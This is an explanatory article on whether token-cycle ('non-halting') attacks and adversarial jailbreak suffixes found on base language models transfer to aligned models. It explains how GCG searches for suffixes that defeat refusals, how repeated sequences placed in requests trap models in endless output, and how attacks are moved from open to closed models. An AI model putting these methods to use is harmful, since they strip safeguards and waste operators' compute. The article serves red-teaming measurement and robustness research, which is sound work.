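# Do token cycles and other adversarial prompts found on a base language model work on an aligned one?

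## Base models, aligned models and attacks that carry over

An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a language model behave in ways its developer did not intend. Researchers often build one on a model they can study closely and then try it on a different model. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Transfer from a base model to an aligned one is of particular interest. A base model has learned only to predict text, and a developer turns it into an aligned model by training it further to follow instructions, end its answers and refuse harmful requests. An attack that still works after this training is evidence that some of the base model's weaknesses remain.

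Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025), in *Non-Halting Queries*, found a simple attack of this sort. When they gave the base version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, a few repeats of a short, meaningless sequence, the model kept repeating it without ever ending its output. Meta trained the aligned version to finish its answers, but it also got stuck when the researchers placed the same repeated sequence inside a request, and so did aligned models from other companies.

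Getting a model to repeat a word forever does not show that an attack can get dangerous help from it. An attack that carries over from a base model to its direct descendant is also weaker evidence about language models in general than one that carries over to an unrelated model.

### How a model writes, and how it stops

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Software called the sampler then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer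 text. Because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input, repetition can make further repetition more likely.

This loop stops when the sampler draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Barolo notes that developers append the end token to every training example during pretraining, so a base model learns to predict it where documents tend to end. That is different from learning to predict it when a question has been answered. Hammouri and colleagues call a query non-halting if the sampler never draws the end token in response.

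The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, from a few thousand to about a million in the models Hammouri and colleagues considered. Many systems stop when the window is full. The mathematical treatment instead assumes a sliding window, in which the model uses only the most recent tokens. Once the output is longer than the window, the original prompt is no longer in it, and the model is continuing only its own text.

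Two settings control how the sampler picks. The model first produces a raw score z for each token, and the temperature τ governs how the scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring token is about 7 times as probable as the other at temperature 1, about 55 times as probable at temperature 0.5, and less than 3 times as probable at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same output.

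The other setting, top-p, limits sampling to the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). Always choosing the most likely token tended to produce dull or looping text, while sampling from the whole vocabulary let in too many odd tokens, which are individually improbable but numerous. If p is 0.9 and one token has a probability of 0.95, that token is the only candidate left, and the sampler behaves as it would at temperature zero. A strong enough loop can therefore continue even under settings meant to add variety.

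### From base model to aligned model

When asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This example comes from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training. The output is a reasonable continuation of the text because lists of questions are common on the web, but an aligned model answers "Paris" and stops.

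Developers turn a base model into an aligned one in stages, beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it on instructions paired with good example responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the response tokens count towards the training loss. Each pair follows a fixed layout called a chat template, in which special tokens mark whose turn it is. A typical training sequence, given in *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response and an end token.

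Models also learn to stop from examples of that form, and they learn it quickly. In an exercise Lambert sets, readers fine-tune a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, on a public set of instructions and print its answers during training. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and finishes with the end token.

The template also changes what an attacker controls. With a base model, the attacker writes the entire input and can fill it with a repeated sequence. With a chat model, the template wraps the user's text in markers, often below a system prompt from the developer, and the model has learned to produce a reply next. A cycle found on a base model becomes only the content of a user's message, which helps to explain why Hammouri and colleagues had to put a request around it.

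The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons between answers instead of example answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which one they prefer. In the standard version, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a constraint on how far the language model can change. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result by training the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used supervised fine-tuning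 and then DPO to align Llama 3, the model family in the opening case.

According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning corrects the model token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Both start from the pretrained weights and shift the model's output probabilities, without adding a separate component that inspects prompts and blocks bad ones. It is therefore at least plausible that a tendency of the base model could persist through this training and reappear when a prompt is far enough from anything in the fine-tuning data, but how often this happens has to be tested.

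### Failing to stop and failing to refuse

This training teaches a model both to end its answers and to refuse harmful requests. Writers often group the two under "alignment", but a model learns them from different examples. Nearly any set of instructions and responses teaches it to stop, whatever the topic. To learn refusal, it needs examples of harmful prompts paired with responses that decline them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing Bianchi and colleagues (2023), reports that making such examples about 5% of the fine-tuning data is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

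A model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse many harmful requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the official instruction-tuned release of Mistral 7B (version 0.3) complied with roughly 70% of the requests on a benchmark of harmful ones. Mistral has not published its alignment procedure, so the reason is unclear. Refusal may also be more fragile than instruction-following. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that models learn refusal as a special-case behaviour, a narrow set of similar responses that is easy to train in and easy for later fine-tuning to overwrite. Safety training also now includes more than refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking on "safe completions", an approach based on whether the output is safe.

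A cycle attack defeats the training that teaches a model when to stop. It harms whoever runs the model by wasting computation, running up a large bill and perhaps making the service unresponsive to other users. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes attacks that deny others timely and reliable access as "availability breakdown". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to give harmful help it learned to refuse, so the harm lies in the content of the answer. Apostol Vassilev, in a presentation on NIST's website, lists jailbreaks under a different attacker goal, "misuse", which means deliberately circumventing the limits a system's owner has placed on its use. A cap on output length stops the endless output of a cycle attack, though the user may still receive a page of nonsense. It does little against jailbreaks, because a harmful answer can be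 short.

This difference is easy to miss because papers use "alignment" in different senses. Hammouri and colleagues describe their attack as bypassing alignment, which is true in the broad sense that an aligned model should give a proper answer and finish it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, explicitly use the word in a narrow sense, to mean ensuring that models do not generate harmful content. A model stuck on one word is still aligned by that definition, so evidence that cycles transfer does not yet show that jailbreaks do.

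Much of the jailbreak evidence concerns adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens, often gibberish to humans, that an attacker appends to a harmful request. Most of these suffixes were found with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from the same work by Zou and colleagues. GCG searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to open its response by agreeing to the request. At each step, it uses the model's gradients (a measure of how small changes to the input would change the output) to shortlist single-token swaps, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best.

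That search looks for a suffix that stops a model from refusing. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it has no learned refusal to defeat. Zou and colleagues therefore ran their search on Vicuna and Guanaco, open models that others had already fine-tuned for conversation. Cycles do not require a model that refuses, because a base model can fail to stop just as an aligned one can.

### Source, target and transfer

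Someone finds an attack on a source model and then tries it on a target model. GCG needs gradients, which require access to the model's weights (white-box access). Companies that sell access to a closed model don't release its weights, so outsiders can at most send prompts and read the answers (black-box access). If the model runs inside another firm's private system, they may not be able to do even that while preparing an attack (no-box access).

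An attacker who can't see a closed model's weights can still attack it by transfer. The attacker downloads an open model, uses full access to its internals to prepare the prompt, and then sends that prompt to the closed model. NIST describes the same procedure for attacks on machine learning generally, and GCG became famous for the claim that suffixes from small open models also worked on commercial chatbots. If attacks did not transfer, keeping the weights secret would be a fair defence against all methods that need them.

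The danger is greatest where many systems are built on one public model. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) considers companies that fine-tune an open release on private data and deploy the result. The attacker prepares the attack without access to the deployed system, knowing only which release it came from. If weaknesses survive fine-tuning, a single prompt developed on the release could work on every model derived from it, including those not yet deployed.

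"Transfers to another model" can mean quite different things depending on how the two are related. Four relations come up in the research.

| Source and target | What they have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its own aligned version | The aligned version starts from the base model's weights | Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 8B Instruct |
| An aligned release and its fine-tuned descendants | The descendants start from the release's weights, safety training included | An open chat model and a firm's customer-service model |
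| One version of a model and the next | The developer, and perhaps data, methods or weights | Gemini 1.5 Pro and a later experimental release |
| One model family and another | No weights, though probably much of the same public text | Vicuna and GPT-4 |

The word "pretrained" makes it easier to mistake evidence about one relation for evidence about another. In many papers it means a base model, but Tan and colleagues use it for a public release that has already had instruction and safety training, so their "pretrain-to-finetune" results belong in the table's second row. Those results concern whether a jailbreak still works after some extra fine-tuning on a task, not whether a weakness remains after alignment itself. Alignment is probably a harder test, since it is meant to change how a model responds to such prompts, and fine-tuning for a task such as customer service usually isn't.

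Models from different developers can also be related through their training data. Vicuna, for example, was trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their suffixes worked much better against OpenAI's models than against some others. Outsiders often cannot check for such links in closed models, because the companies decide how much to disclose about their training data.

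## How transfer is measured

Suppose researchers take 100 harmful requests and use a source model to find an adversarial suffix for each one. Of the 100 resulting prompts, 60 get a harmful answer from the source model and 30 get one from the target model. Of the prompts that work on the target, 24 also work on the source. Without the suffixes, the target answers 10 of the 100 requests.

In this hypothetical example, the attack's transfer rate is 20, 24, 30, 40 or 50%, depending on the measure, so two papers could describe the same result very differently.

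| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) on the target | successes on the target ÷ all prompts | 30/100 = 30% |
| Transfer success rate (TSR) | successes on both models ÷ all prompts | 24/100 = 24% |
| Conditional rate | successes on both models ÷ successes on the source | 24/60 = 40% |
| Change in ASR | target ASR with the suffix − target ASR without it | 30 − 10 = 20 points |
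| Transfer ratio | target ASR ÷ source ASR | 30/60 = 0.5 |

### Successes on one model or on both

The attack success rate (ASR) on the target matters most to someone defending a deployed system, because an attacker has no reason to care whether a prompt also works elsewhere. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside the ASR on the source. But the target ASR alone does not show that success on the source had anything to do with success on the target.

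Tan and colleagues use the TSR, which counts a prompt only if it works on both models. It therefore leaves out the six prompts in the example that failed on the source and worked on the target. The TSR also cannot exceed the source's own ASR, because every prompt it counts must succeed on the source. In the example, it could not pass 60% even if the target complied with every prompt.

That ceiling matters when researchers compare attack methods, because the TSR equals the source ASR multiplied by the conditional rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). A second method that succeeded on 90 source prompts and transferred at the same 40% rate would have a TSR of 36%. It would look more transferable, even though it was better only at attacking the source model.

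The conditional rate is the share of prompts successful on the source model that also work on the target. It is the measure closest to what people usually mean by transfer, but it can mislead when few prompts worked on the source. If an attack produced only two prompts that worked on the source, and both also worked on the target, its conditional rate is 100%.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap chance would produce. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the other, about 18 of the 100 prompts would work on both (60% of 30). The actual overlap is 24. Of the prompts that worked on the source, 40% also worked on the target (24 of 60), compared with 15% of those that failed on the source (6 of 40).

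Even that gap does not prove a shared weakness, because some requests are mild enough that most models will answer them. Suppose the 10 requests that needed no suffix are all among the 24 joint successes. Without them, 90 prompts remain, with 50 successes on the source, 20 on the target and 14 on both. The conditional rate falls to 28%, and the overlap expected by chance is 11. The charts of transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) likewise omit prompts that succeed with no suffix.

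### Subtracting what the model would have done anyway

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, deal with the same problem by reporting the change in ASR from a baseline without a suffix. Without one, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to none of the requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues published, while Vicuna 7B did so for 8% and Koala 7B for 32%. An attack with an ASR of 32% on Koala could therefore have had no effect.

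The change in ASR is a net figure, so it can hide new refusals. If, out of 100 requests, a suffix gets the model to answer 25 it would have refused and to refuse 5 it would have answered, the change is 20 points. Meade and colleagues also set negative changes to zero, which raises averages slightly. For example, three runs with changes of +6, −6 and 0 would average 2 points instead of 0. Finally, a suffix can't raise ASR much on a model that already refuses very little. One model in the study, which the researchers fine-tuned on a small general-purpose instruction set, gave harmful answers to 76% of the AdvBench requests with no suffix, so no suffix could add more than 24 points. This limit is likely to affect any comparison that involves a base model.

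### Ratios between models

In their survey *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide the target ASR by the source ASR. A ratio near 1 means the attack works about as often on the target as on the source. The ratio does not depend on whether the same prompts worked on both. In the example, it would still be 0.5 if none of the 30 prompts that succeeded on the target were among the 60 that succeeded on the source.

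Ratios also become erratic when the source ASR is small. In the survey's tests, DrAttack had the highest average ratio, 2.62, although it succeeded on only 11.42% of target prompts. The attack with the highest target ASR, 43.42%, had a ratio of 0.46. Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts built against a well-defended source can fail there and still get past a weaker target. That may well happen, but averaging the ratios probably raises DrAttack's figure too. Its ASR on one of the four source models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 2.5% in the survey's main tests, so a 10% ASR on a target would give a ratio of 4 for that pair. Dividing DrAttack's average target ASR by its average source ASR gives about 0.44.

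The survey also measures how widely an attack's successes are spread across models. Its concentration index takes each model's share of the attack's total success, squares the shares and adds them up:

CIPA = Σ (α(i) / Σ α(j))², where α(i) is the ASR on model i.

With ten models, the index runs from 0.1 (equal success on all of them) to 1 (success on only one). The 13 attacks in the survey scored between 0.11 and 0.16. A low score does not mean an attack is dangerous, since a success rate of 1% on every model gives the same score as a rate of 99% on every model.

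### Strength, success and prediction

All the measures so far count a prompt as either working or failing. But at temperatures above zero, a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) therefore sample ten answers to every prompt and score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A prompt's strength is the mean of the ten scores, and its success is the highest of them. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9.

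They then test how well strength on the source predicts success on the target, where a top score of at least 0.5 counts as success. They measure this with the transfer AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target had higher strength on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. In the example of 100 prompts, where the source result is only a yes or a no, the AUROC would be about 0.64.

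Because the AUROC measures only ranking, it does not show how often an attack works. It could be close to 1 even if only a handful of prompts in ten thousand succeeded on the target. Angell and colleagues also calculate it on a fixed pool of 10,329 prompts, made by applying 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 requests. A high value may be partly due to some techniques working better than others against almost any model.

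A separate set of experiments uses a graded version of the conditional rate, which is the average success on the target of all prompts whose strength on the source is above a threshold. The threshold varies from 0.5 to 0.9. This standard is much stricter for the source, which has to give harmful answers fairly consistently, than for the target, which has to give only one in ten tries. If each answer from the target had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, at least one of the ten would be harmful 65% of the time.

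### Deciding which answers count

All of these rates depend on a judge, the rule or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. The simplest judge, which Zou and colleagues used, searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts any answer without one as a success. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them real jailbreaks. Phrase matching had an agreement score of around 80% but wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless responses.

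Phrase matching would be especially misleading when comparing base and aligned models. Almost anything a base model writes would count as a success, including a list of further questions. A cycle attack would also count as a jailbreak, since a page of one repeated word contains no refusal.

Other researchers use safety classifiers, which are language models fine-tuned to label answers as harmful or harmless. Meade and colleagues use Meta's Llama Guard. Tan and colleagues use the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier's instructions are not to count vague or very short answers as harmful, and to require actual code when the request is for a program. A third approach is to prompt a general-purpose model to grade answers. Angell and colleagues do this with StrongREJECT, which scores how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful aim. They found that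 weaker judges often counted any non-refusal as a success and so significantly overestimated transfer.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared a HarmBench-type classifier with three general-purpose models on 596 human-labelled answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that are flagged. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it missed few harmful answers but also flagged some harmless ones. The general-purpose models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

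These differences are large enough to obscure most findings about transfer. The reported ASR equals the true ASR times the judge's recall, divided by its precision. If those figures held for a target with a true ASR of 30%, the measured ASR would be 35% with the classifier, about 2% with the general-purpose judge that has the lowest recall, and between 21 and 24% with the one that has the highest. The TSR is affected more, because the judge has to be right twice. With a recall of 0.65 and independent errors, it would detect only 42% of true joint successes.

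*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automated judges. On average, the four it tested did only slightly better than chance when compared with human labels for 6,642 answers, which four open models gave to direct harmful requests and several kinds of attack. The humans labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already marked as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The result therefore applies only to doubtful cases, though attacks tend to produce many of them.

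The same work found that some attacks raise their reported success mainly by exploiting the judge's mistakes. An attack that makes many attempts and keeps the best is more likely to get a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers will produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, so that 30% at a precision of 0.6 becomes 18%. This removes false positives but does not add back the harmful answers the judge missed.

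Some checks have gone much better. Ball and colleagues found that their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a judge made of several cooperating models produced an ASR within 0.34 percentage points of the human figure, while Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points. Agreement depends heavily on which answers the humans look at, and two ASRs can match because false alarms and misses cancel out. (The multi-model judge also scored 0.99 on F1, a combination of precision and recall, so that is not what happened there.)

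Researchers also define "harmful" differently. Tan and colleagues had two annotators read 50 answers that their classifier had marked as successes. They found specific, actionable harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague, incomplete or buried in role play, and none were gibberish. Counting only specific, actionable content would have cut the successes in this sample by about a quarter. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a looser definition. They counted instructions that would fail in practice as harmful if the answer was an attempt to comply.

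### Sampling, answer length and repeated runs

The judge can assess only the text it receives, and a short length limit can cut off an answer before it reaches anything harmful or before the model declines. Meade and colleagues always took the most probable token and stopped each answer at 64 tokens, or a few sentences. Angell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and allowed 384 tokens. An answer's opening words also don't reliably show whether the rest is harmful. One answer that Meade and colleagues print begins by agreeing to a request about shoplifting and then gives advice on avoiding theft.

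Angell and colleagues note that some versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at temperature zero. The search for a suffix adds more randomness, because the quality of the suffix GCG finds can depend on where it starts. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original GCG work on Llama 2 7B Chat, the best of three suffixes had an ASR of 84.6% on the requests used to find it, close to the 88% that Zou and colleagues had reported. The mean of the three was 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 30.0 points. Two papers could therefore appear to disagree about the same attack if one reported its best suffix and the other its average.

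Yang and colleagues saw a similar spread with a slightly modified GCG. Over three runs, its ASR averaged 31.5% on the source model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points, and 46.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, for a transfer ratio of about 1.5. The ratio would be 0.8 if the source ASR were one standard deviation higher, and 12 if it were one lower. Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests, or 10,000 per model, so that their results wouldn't depend on a few lucky or unlucky searches.

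Using fewer requests also makes the measured rates less precise. With 100 prompts, the 30% ASR in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The conditional rate is based on only 60 prompts, so its margin is about 12 points. Meade and colleagues used 25 requests to find and first test each suffix, so one extra success raises the ASR by 4 points. Similar requests provide less information than the same number of varied ones. For example, 25 of the original AdvBench instructions contain the word "bomb".

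Chat templates and system prompts can change the result even when the model's weights stay the same. The system prompt that Meade and colleagues used for Llama 2 includes instructions to answer safely and, if a question makes no sense, to explain why instead of answering. The second instruction could plausibly help against gibberish suffixes in particular. Gemma, another model in the study, takes no system prompt, so a comparison of the two models is partly a comparison of their prompts. The problem is worse with closed models, because the company may have added filters or blocked a known attack. Meade and colleagues put little weight on their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results for this reason.

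### Measures for endless output

A short program can detect cycles by checking whether the model produced its end token and whether the output repeats, so researchers don't need a judge of harm. One measure is the share of tokens that lead to endless output when used in a query. Hammouri and colleagues measured this on 100 tokens picked at random. The result is an attack success rate (ASR) with tokens in place of harmful requests. Random selection matters because a hand-picked token shows only that at least one such token exists.

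Another measure is how many times the prompt must repeat a word before the model continues the repetition. A word that works after five copies affects the model more strongly than one that needs 500, but both count equally in the share of words that work. That share may also change considerably with the number of copies used in the test.

Hammouri and colleagues describe the length of a looping output as ℓ = b + r·c + j, where b is the number of tokens before the loop starts, c is the length of the cycle, r is the number of complete repetitions in the output, and j is the number of tokens left over. If a model writes 5 tokens, falls into a three-token cycle and reaches 1,000 tokens, it has completed 331 repetitions with 2 tokens left over.

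Transfer measures are less informative if researchers test only cycles that have already trapped the base model. The source ASR is then always 100%, and the target ASR, the TSR, the conditional rate and the overlap expected by chance are all the same number. To find out whether cycles that trap the base model are more likely to trap the aligned one, researchers would also have to test cycles that failed on the base model.

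Every experiment has to stop generating text at some point, usually at a cap on output length. A long essay can also reach the cap, so the program has to check for repetition to identify a loop. Even then, with a cap of 4,000 tokens, a loop that would have ended at token 5,000 looks the same as one that would have continued forever. A higher cap makes it less likely that the two are confused, but showing that an output would never end also requires an argument about how the model generates text.

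## Theory: when a repeating output never stops

Hammouri and colleagues prove that, at temperature zero, a loop that has lasted for a certain number of tokens will never end.

### When a loop becomes permanent

They call a prompt a cyclic anomaly if, after an opening of b tokens, its output repeats a cycle of c tokens up to the last token observed. The observed length ℓ must be greater than b + c, so at least the first token of the cycle has appeared a second time. This definition includes loops that are about to stop.

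The theorem concerns a model with a sliding window of w tokens. At temperature zero, the model's output loops forever if and only if the loop has held up to ℓ = b + c + w.

One direction is trivial, since an endless loop must still be going at that point. The other holds because, at temperature zero, the contents of the window completely determine the next token. If the same w tokens fill the window twice, the model outputs the same next token both times. The window's new contents are then also the same, so everything that followed the first time follows again.

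Suppose w = 4 and the model has written s A B A B A B. Here b = 1 and c = 2, and the output is b + c + w = 7 tokens long.

| Window | Contents | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 2 to 5 | A B A B | A |
| Tokens 3 to 6 | B A B A | B |
| Tokens 4 to 7 | A B A B | must be A |

The last window matches the first, so token 8 must be A. The window then holds B A B A, which led to B before and must again. The end token can never appear, because neither of the two windows leads to it. If the output had been one token shorter, B A B A would have been in the window for the first time, and any token could have come next.

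The theorem requires so much output because, until the window is full, each new token makes the input longer. A model that has written a word 1,000 times has responded to 1,000 different inputs, and it could still stop at the next one. If a one-token cycle starts immediately, a model with a window of 8,000 tokens has to write 8,001 before the loop is certain to be permanent. Hammouri and colleagues could not get that far with GPT-4o, which has a window of 128,000 tokens, because OpenAI's interface cut off answers at 4,096.

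### Loops as fixed points

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Here, the function takes a full window, runs the model for one complete cycle of c tokens, and returns the new window. In the example, the first step turns A B A B into B A B A and the second turns it back, so A B A B is a fixed point of the two-step function. For a one-token cycle, one step returns A A A A unchanged.

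The original prompt no longer matters at this stage. Hammouri and colleagues show that any full window taken from a permanent loop, used as a prompt, continues the loop at once. This also lets a researcher test a suspected cycle more quickly, by filling the window with copies of it and running the model for c more tokens. If the window comes back unchanged, the loop is permanent. The test does not show whether a short prompt would lead the model into the loop.

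In a paper that applies control theory to language models, Pakniyat (2026) proves a related result: at temperature zero, with a sliding window, any output that never stops must eventually repeat, because there are only finitely many possible windows and one has to recur. This doesn't explain the loops people see, although Pakniyat presents it as the reason models loop. GPT-2 small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, has about 10^4,814 possible full windows, so a cycle could be far too long for anyone to observe. The cycles in this research are often only a few tokens long.

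### Above temperature zero

At higher temperatures, the same window can lead to different tokens, so the proof no longer works. If the sampler draws from the whole vocabulary, the end token always has some chance of appearing. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) show in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that this chance never falls below some minimum ξ > 0 in models whose internal values stay within bounds, as standard normalisation ensures. The probability that the output continues past t tokens is then at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

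The output will therefore end, but it may take a very long time. If the end token had a one-in-a-million chance at every step, the average output would be a million tokens long. Temperature strongly affects how easily a model leaves a repetitive state. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny model with a two-token vocabulary and a context window of three tokens. They measured how many steps it took to settle into its long-run mix of outputs from any starting point. It took about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, and at temperature 0.2 it had not settled after a million.

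Top-p sampling can make a loop permanent again, because it leaves only one candidate when a token's probability is above p. If the next token in the cycle has a probability above p in each of the c windows, the theorem's reasoning applies as it does at temperature zero. With p = 0.9, a loop whose tokens all have a probability of 0.95 would never end. Without top-p, the same loop would have a 0.6% chance of repeating exactly for another 100 tokens.

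Samplers usually apply the temperature before top-p, so a higher temperature can keep tokens that top-p would otherwise remove. If only two tokens were at all likely and one had a probability of 0.95 at temperature 1, its probability would be about 0.81 at temperature 2. This is below a top-p threshold of 0.9, so the other token would become a candidate again.

A loop's tokens can reach such high probabilities because repetition tends to reinforce itself. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) put more and more copies of a sentence in a model's context and found that the probability of another repetition rose almost steadily, then levelled off. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports the same rapid rise with a repeated sentence about a cemetery. Under top-p sampling, the loop never stops if the probability of every token in it levels off above p, but a single token below p gives the sampler a chance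 to leave on every pass.

An output can also be endless without repeating exactly. Welleck and colleagues prove that top-p sampling and top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most probable tokens) can exclude the end token at every step while still leaving several other tokens to choose from. Their proof uses an artificial network built to rank the end token last, so it doesn't show that this is common. They also propose always keeping the end token among the candidates. Given the same minimum probability ξ, this guarantees that the output eventually stops, though again perhaps not soon.

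### Windows, limits and rounding

The theorem assumes a sliding window and a sampler with no output limit. Many real systems meet neither condition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that loops in production continue until something external stops them, such as a maximum number of tokens. If that limit is below b + c + w, the theorem cannot establish whether the loop would have lasted forever.

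Even a sliding window may not behave as the theorem requires. To save time, software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recalculating them. Pakniyat proves that this gives exactly the same output as recalculating, as long as tokens are only added. But if the software drops the oldest token and keeps the stored results for the rest, those results still depend on the dropped token. Two windows with the same tokens could then lead to different outputs.

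Rounding errors can also change which token a model ranks as most probable. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave models two copies of a token and recorded the most probable next one. Changing how the software grouped inputs for processing altered none of 18,254 results with 32-bit arithmetic, but 163 of 3,683 (about 4%) with a common 16-bit format. Lower precision mostly changed results where the top two tokens were nearly tied, so it probably matters little in a loop whose next token is almost certain.

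### How often loops occur

The theorem shows when a loop is permanent, but not how likely a model is to enter one. Hammouri and colleagues argue informally that loops should be easy to find because training text covers only a tiny fraction of possible token sequences. When a prompt is nonsense, the model has little to base its predictions on except the pattern in the prompt, so it continues that pattern.

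The first part is certainly true. Zekri and colleagues put GPT-3's training data at about 5 × 10^11 tokens, compared with roughly 10^9,632 possible steps from one context window to the next. But almost every long prompt is new to a model, including sensible ones that cause no trouble, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The argument therefore depends on how strongly models copy patterns, which researchers have to measure.

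*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020), an earlier paper, tried to predict how often loops occur. It started with a simplified model in which each word depends only on the one before, and attributed repetition to "high-inflow" words, which are likely to follow many other words.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested this idea on 17 real models. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly produced the most probable next token, using only the last two tokens as context. In eight models, at least 30% of the runs ended in a repeating token, with one such token dominating. The most common end points had high inflow, but mainly because they were common words. Compared with words of similar frequency, they stood out in only 1 of the 13 models where the comparison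 was possible.

Models of similar size, trained on the same text, also differed greatly. With very short windows, about 43% of runs ended at a self-repeating token in Pythia 160M, but only 5% did in GPT-Neo 125M. Such endings disappeared in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens (Vera Zúñiga, 2026, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*). Those runs started from random tokens, so they do not show what happens when an attacker supplies the repetition.

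### From a base model to its aligned version

The proof also assumes that the model's weights never change. Fine-tuning changes them, so a fixed point of the old model may not be a fixed point of the new one. Hammouri and colleagues nevertheless argue that fine-tuning hides loops instead of removing them. They say it can teach a model not to engage with nonsensical prompts, but a request that gets the model to write the repeated sequence itself will bring the loop back. This is a conjecture and doesn't follow from the theorem.

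The conjecture is more plausible for strong loops than for weak ones. For a loop to survive, the aligned model has to rank the cycle's next token first in each of the c windows. If that token had a probability of 99.9% in the base model at temperature 1, its score was at least 6.9 higher than any other token's, and fine-tuning would have to close that gap in at least one window to break the loop. It might do so by raising the score of the end token, which developers want the model to produce more readily. But ordinary question-and-answer examples contain nothing like a window full of repeated nonsense, so it is hard to predict how training on them would change the scores there.

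Vera Zúñiga's test of doubled tokens shows how fragile weak loops can be. Of 3,471 strings tested on Pythia 410M, only eight were fixed points, and rounding the weights to 4 bits eliminated all eight.

The rounding was cruder than the methods used in deployed systems, and a loop that fills a long window may be harder to break than one based on two tokens. Retraining had less effect than rounding. A second Pythia 410M, trained on the same text with duplicates removed, differed on only two of the 3,471 strings, so it must share at least six of the original eight fixed points.

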